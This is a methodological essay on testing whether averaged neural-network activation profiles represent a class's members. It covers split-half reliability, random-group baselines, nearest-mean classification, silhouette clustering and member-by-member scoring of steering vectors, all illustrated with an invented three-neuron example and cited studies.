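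A second popular measure uses only the 60 photographs that activate the neuron most. Of these, 59 showed Monarchs, but they make up less than 5 percent of the Monarch photographs, so they are weaker evidence of a butterfly detector than they appear to be. Gale and colleagues therefore recommend counting hits and false alarms, and plotting every member of the class as a point.

They also report that, at the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, more than 99 percent of the photographs above it were not of Monarchs. This is partly because other photographs outnumbered Monarchs by about 580 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. They probably understate the spread within the class, because they used only photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

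In the invented example, neuron 2 has a selectivity of (6 − 0)/(6 + 0) = 1, although 40 members don't activate it. Neuron 1 has a selectivity of only 0.5, although every member activates it more strongly than any input from the comparison class does. A neuron's selectivity therefore doesn't show whether the class members share a feature.

Counting the members that activate each neuron separately doesn't show which members are the exceptions. If neurons 2 and 3 were independent, about 24 members would activate both and about 24 would activate neither. Counting jointly for both neurons gives zero in each case, which reveals the split, but a layer with 4,096 neurons has more than eight million pairs to check. The counts also miss subgroups that activate the same neuron at different strengths, such as 5 and 15.

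A feature can be important even if few members of a class have it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote 5 percent of a language model's training examples so that they showed a trait such as cheerfulness or overconfidence. This was enough to make the model show the trait. An average over all the examples would contain the feature at only a twentieth of its strength in the rewritten examples.

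### Agreement between random halves

To test whether an average is stable, a researcher can split the class at random into two halves, average each, and measure how well the averages agree. Repeating this with many random splits gives a more reliable figure. Each half has only half the data, so its average is noisier than the average of the full class. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

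agreement for the full class = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the agreement between the halves, usually a correlation across neurons. The same correction applies approximately to the cosine similarity of profiles, which is easier to follow in a small example. If L is the length of the true profile, W the within-class variance and n the number of members, then roughly

r = L² / (L² + 2W/n), which the correction turns into L² / (L² + W/n)

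For the mixed class, L² is 17, W is 50 and n is 100. The agreement between halves is 0.94, or 0.97 after the correction. With 1,000 members, the corrected figure would be 0.997. The mixed class passes because random halves contain similar proportions of the two kinds, which keeps the mean stable. As n grows, W/n shrinks towards zero however large W is, so any class with a nonzero profile will pass if it has enough members.

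The same is true of surveys of people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) splits its respondents into random halves 1,000 times and ranks the questions by their average answer in each half. The two rankings correlate at 0.98. This shows that another sample of respondents would give similar averages, but the respondents may still disagree with each other.

Braun's steering vectors are another example. Most were stable from one sample to the next but still pushed the model in the wrong direction on many test questions.

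A researcher can get more out of the test by running the formula backwards, from halves to single members:

agreement between two members = r / (r + (n/2) · (1 − r))

This gives 0.25 for the mixed class. A class with the same profile but a within-class variance of 3 would score 0.85, though the ordinary test gives the two classes almost the same value, 0.97 and 0.998. A low value can result either from two kinds of member in the class or from harmless scatter over thousands of dimensions. Directional agreement, described in the section on steering vectors, has the same ambiguity.

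What the halves do catch is an average that depends on a few members, which matters most for comparing classes. Noise makes two profiles look less alike than they are. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the usual formula for correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

The reliabilities are the corrected split-half values. The paper compares how much irrelevant text changes the answers of eight language models, question by question. On one benchmark, every model had a reliability of at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would be measured as at least 0.22. For two classes with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the measured correlation would be only 60 percent of the true one.

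Subtracting the overall average before comparing the halves makes the test more informative, since activity common to all classes makes any two raw averages agree. In the example, raw averages of the halves agree at 0.99. Recordings of the same speaker should also go into the same half, because otherwise the halves can agree due to shared voices.

### Comparison with random groups

If the class label has nothing to do with what a layer represents, the class average should look like the average of a random group. To test this, a researcher draws many random groups from all the inputs and computes the length of each group's profile. The share of random groups with a profile at least as long as the class's profile shows how easily the result could arise by chance.

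The random groups must be the same size as the class, because the averages of smaller groups tend to be further from the overall average. In the example, the profile of the mixed class has a length of 4.1. The profiles of random groups drawn from the same 200 inputs typically have a length of 0.46 for groups of 100 and 1.2 for groups of 25.

The mixed class also passes this test easily. Its average differs clearly from a random one because both kinds activate neuron 1 strongly, and neurons 2 and 3 are never active in the comparison class. Passing the test shows only that membership makes some difference to the average, not that every member contributes to the difference or that it is the one the researcher has in mind. For example, if all recordings of one phoneme came from the same microphone, the microphone alone could separate them from random groups. Drawing the random recordings from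 that microphone too would rule out this explanation.

Failing the test is also ambiguous. A class can have a profile close to that of a random group, as the "Latino-Hispanic" category in FairFace does, either because its members differ widely or because they are similar to one another but lie near the middle of the dataset.

### Assigning new members to the nearest average

For recognition, the direct test is to compute the class averages from some of the inputs and assign each remaining input to the class with the nearest average. The accuracy needs a baseline, such as one divided by the number of classes, which is the level it falls to in the theory of Avidan and colleagues when random spread overwhelms the averages. If the classes differ greatly in size, always guessing the largest class gives a higher baseline.

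The test inputs must not contribute to the averages. Each input shifts its own class average towards itself, and in a layer with many dimensions this small shift can determine the result. In the earlier example, with 4,096 dimensions and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, suppose 44 inputs from one class are divided at random into two groups of 22. An input's squared distance is about 39.1 from the average it helped to compute and 42.8 from the other. This gap is so consistent that almost every input would be assigned to its own group, even though the groups are random. Accuracy on new inputs would be about 50 percent.

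In the invented example, all 200 inputs are closest to their own class average. This includes the members of the second kind, which the average describes badly, because they are even further from the comparison class. The test would reveal the split only if the researcher added a third class near one of the two kinds. For instance, if the third class had an average of (6, 1, 8), all 40 members of the second kind would be closer to that average than to their own. A good result therefore shows that the averages are enough to separate these particular classes, but it is little evidence of how the members are arranged.

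*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) uses class averages to check the predictions of models that process both images and text. By default, it averages over 16 images per class, though performance hardly improves beyond four. According to the paper, however, a single average under-represents classes with several visual subgroups. On a set of bird photographs with such subgroups, the method's advantage shrank when the averaged images were a biased selection.

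Overall accuracy can be high despite this problem. If classification using the averages is correct for 99 percent of a common kind of input but only 40 percent of a rare kind that makes up 5 percent of the inputs, overall accuracy is still 96 percent. Where subgroup labels exist, researchers should report the accuracy for each subgroup.

The test can also fail when the classes are easy to tell apart by other means. Suppose all members of one class have the value 0 along some direction, while half of another class has −5 and half has +5. The averages are identical, so assigning inputs by their distance to the average cannot separate the classes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which Braun's thesis includes, would detect the difference. It compares the share of each class that lies below each value along the direction and takes the largest difference. In this example the statistic is one-half,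 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Looking for clusters

The tests so far depend mostly on means, variances and counts. To find out whether a class consists of several kinds, researchers have to look at how the members lie relative to each other. One common measure is the silhouette score. After a clustering method has divided the members, each member gets the score

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means the member is much closer to its own cluster. In the invented class, dividing the members into the two kinds gives an average score of 0.88.

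This number means little without a comparison, because clustering can also produce a respectable score from a class with no subgroups. For example, cutting a single bell curve at its middle gives an average silhouette of about 0.55. It is better to generate artificial members from a bell-shaped cloud with the same average and covariance as the class, cluster them the same way, and compare the results. Dividing the mixed class in two reduces its within-class variance by 96 percent, from 50 to 2. Dividing a bell-shaped cloud the same way reduces it by only about 62 percent, so the class has a gap that the variances alone don't explain.

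In layers with many dimensions, the silhouette score can also be low despite a clear split. If the centers of two subgroups are 2 apart in the 4,096-dimensional example, the gap is 20 standard deviations wide. But two members of the same subgroup are typically 9.05 apart and members of different subgroups 9.27, so the score is only about 0.02. Reducing the activations to the few directions with the most variance before computing the score would make the split obvious, provided that the subgroups differ along those directions.

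*Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* applies the silhouette score to class profiles, one for each letter or phoneme, to find layers that represent sounds in well-separated groups. Each class is a single point in this analysis, so even a perfect score would not show that the members of any class are alike.

The scores depended on the distance at which the clustering method stopped merging profiles. To check the approach, the group trained the first five layers of a network to predict phonemes, then added layers that predict letters. Phonemes should therefore form the best clusters in the fifth layer. The score rose sharply from the fourth layer to the fifth at the two larger distance thresholds, but at the two smaller ones it was lower than for an ordinary letter network. The group's explanation is that the fifth layer spreads the phonemes evenly, and that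 a small threshold makes the method split what is really one cluster.

In the ordinary network, letters scored higher than phonemes in all but the last two layers. This surprised the researchers, who expected a network that outputs letters to separate letters best at the end. In layer 5, letters had their highest score and phonemes their lowest, which the researchers suspect is an artefact of the rare letter "j".

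The formula makes this plausible. Suppose the other letters are all 4 apart from each other and 10 from "j". If "j" is in one cluster and the other letters are in another, each of those letters scores (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6, even though they form no groups among themselves. The average for "j" is also noisier than the others, which tends to move it away from them. The group concludes that the score can help researchers choose which layers to inspect but can't identify meaningful groups on its own.

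*SubFlow* (2026) clusters the members of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes separately, then ranks the classes by a combination of the number of clusters, the silhouette score and the stability of the clusters. The 15 lowest-ranked classes each form one compact cluster, while the 15 highest-ranked each form several. These extremes don't show where among the other 970 classes a single average stops being adequate.

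A sharp average doesn't show that a class is uniform. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) produces average pictures of concepts from an image generator. The single average for "fan" showed only an electric fan, the dominant kind, but averaging each cluster separately revealed other kinds.

A cluster score can't show why a class is split, so researchers also have to look at the members. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) examines 50 ImageNet photographs labeled "tiger cat", which form two clusters in several late layers of an image network. One cluster contained mislabeled tigers. The right response is to correct the labels, because averaging each cluster separately would treat the tigers as a second kind of tiger cat.

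Comparing the members a network classifies correctly with those it gets wrong can also expose such errors. Krug and colleagues relabeled 90 percent of the T-shirts in a set of clothing test images as trousers. The profile of the "trousers" that the network got wrong then resembled the profile of correctly classified T-shirts, though the researchers had introduced the error themselves and knew where to look. When the wrong labels were in the training data, correctly and wrongly classified members of a class had similar profiles, but this also happens when a network can't tell two classes apart.

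### Scoring an intervention member by member

None of these tests shows whether adding an average, or a difference of averages, changes what a network does. To test this, researchers run each input with and without the addition and record the change in a score for the desired behaviour. They should report the share of inputs whose score falls as well as the average change.

Braun and colleagues compared steering vectors computed from different types of prompt. The vectors from every type raised the average score, but they lowered the score for between 29 and 43 percent of inputs.

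Suppose the later layers in the invented example score an input for the mixed class by the absolute difference between neurons 2 and 3. Members of both kinds then score about 10, and the comparison class scores 0. The difference between the two class averages is (4, 6, 4). Adding it to a member raises neuron 2 by 2 more than neuron 3, which raises the score by 2 for the 60 members of the first kind and lowers it by 2 for the other 40. The average change of +0.4 looks like a weak success because it doesn't show that the scores of 40 percent of the members fell.

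If the later layers added neurons 2 and 3 together instead, every member's score would rise by 10. The class would be just as mixed, but the mixture wouldn't matter for the intervention. Scoring each member therefore detects only differences that affect the chosen behaviour.

The share of reversals is hard to interpret without the size of the changes. A share of one-half could mean that the vector has almost no effect and small accidental changes go both ways, or that it has a strong intended effect on half the inputs and an equally strong opposite effect on the rest. Tan and colleagues show the whole distribution of changes for each dataset, which distinguishes these cases. Adding a vector of the same length in a random direction gives a baseline for the accidental changes.

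### An order of checks

The results for the invented class show how far the tests can disagree.

| Test | Result for the mixed class | Does it reveal the split? |
|---|---|---|
| Between-class share of variance | 80%, 42% and 25% for the three neurons | No, but it singles out neurons 2 and 3 |
| Share of members active | 100%, 60% and 40% | Only if neurons 2 and 3 are counted jointly |
| Random halves | Agreement of 0.94, or 0.97 after correction | No |
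| Random groups | Profile length of 4.1, compared with 0.46 | No |
| Nearest class average | All 200 inputs correct | No |
| Clustering of members | Variance falls by 96%, compared with 62% for a bell-shaped cloud | Yes |
| Intervention | 60 members move up and 40 move down | Yes, if the later layers use the gap |

A sensible order begins with cheap checks that can make the later ones unnecessary.

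1. Look at a random sample of members before computing anything. Wrong labels, failed alignment and obvious subgroups are often visible at this stage.
2. Compare random halves, keeping related inputs together. If the halves disagree, the class needs more members before its average is worth interpreting.
3. Compare the class with random groups of the same size. If it doesn't stand out, its spread can help to show whether it is mixed or lies in the middle.
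4. List the variance and the share of active members for the neurons that stand out in the profile. For a comparison between classes, the researcher can often stop here, as long as the conclusion concerns the averages and not every member.
5. For a claim about typical members, cluster the members with several settings, compare the result with a bell-shaped cloud, and look at examples from each cluster. If the class is split, compute separate averages and check them on inputs that played no part in finding the clusters.
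6. For recognition, measure accuracy on new inputs. For steering, score the intervention on each new input. These tests are necessary whatever the earlier ones found, and a mixed class can still pass them.

None of the steps has a cut-off that suits every network. The values depend on the number of dimensions, the size of the class and the other classes in the comparison, so it is better to compare them with results from random groups, artificial clouds and random vectors than with a fixed number.

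Anyone who publishes a class average should report how many members it includes and how many speakers, texts or other independent sources they come from. They should also report the variance or range of each important neuron's activation, the share of members that activate it, and which classes went into the baseline. Readers should also see some of the members. Krug and colleagues, for example, compute profiles of their relabeled classes from 200 examples per group and print randomly chosen images next to the profiles. It would also help to show a few members far from the average, since the average describes those worst.
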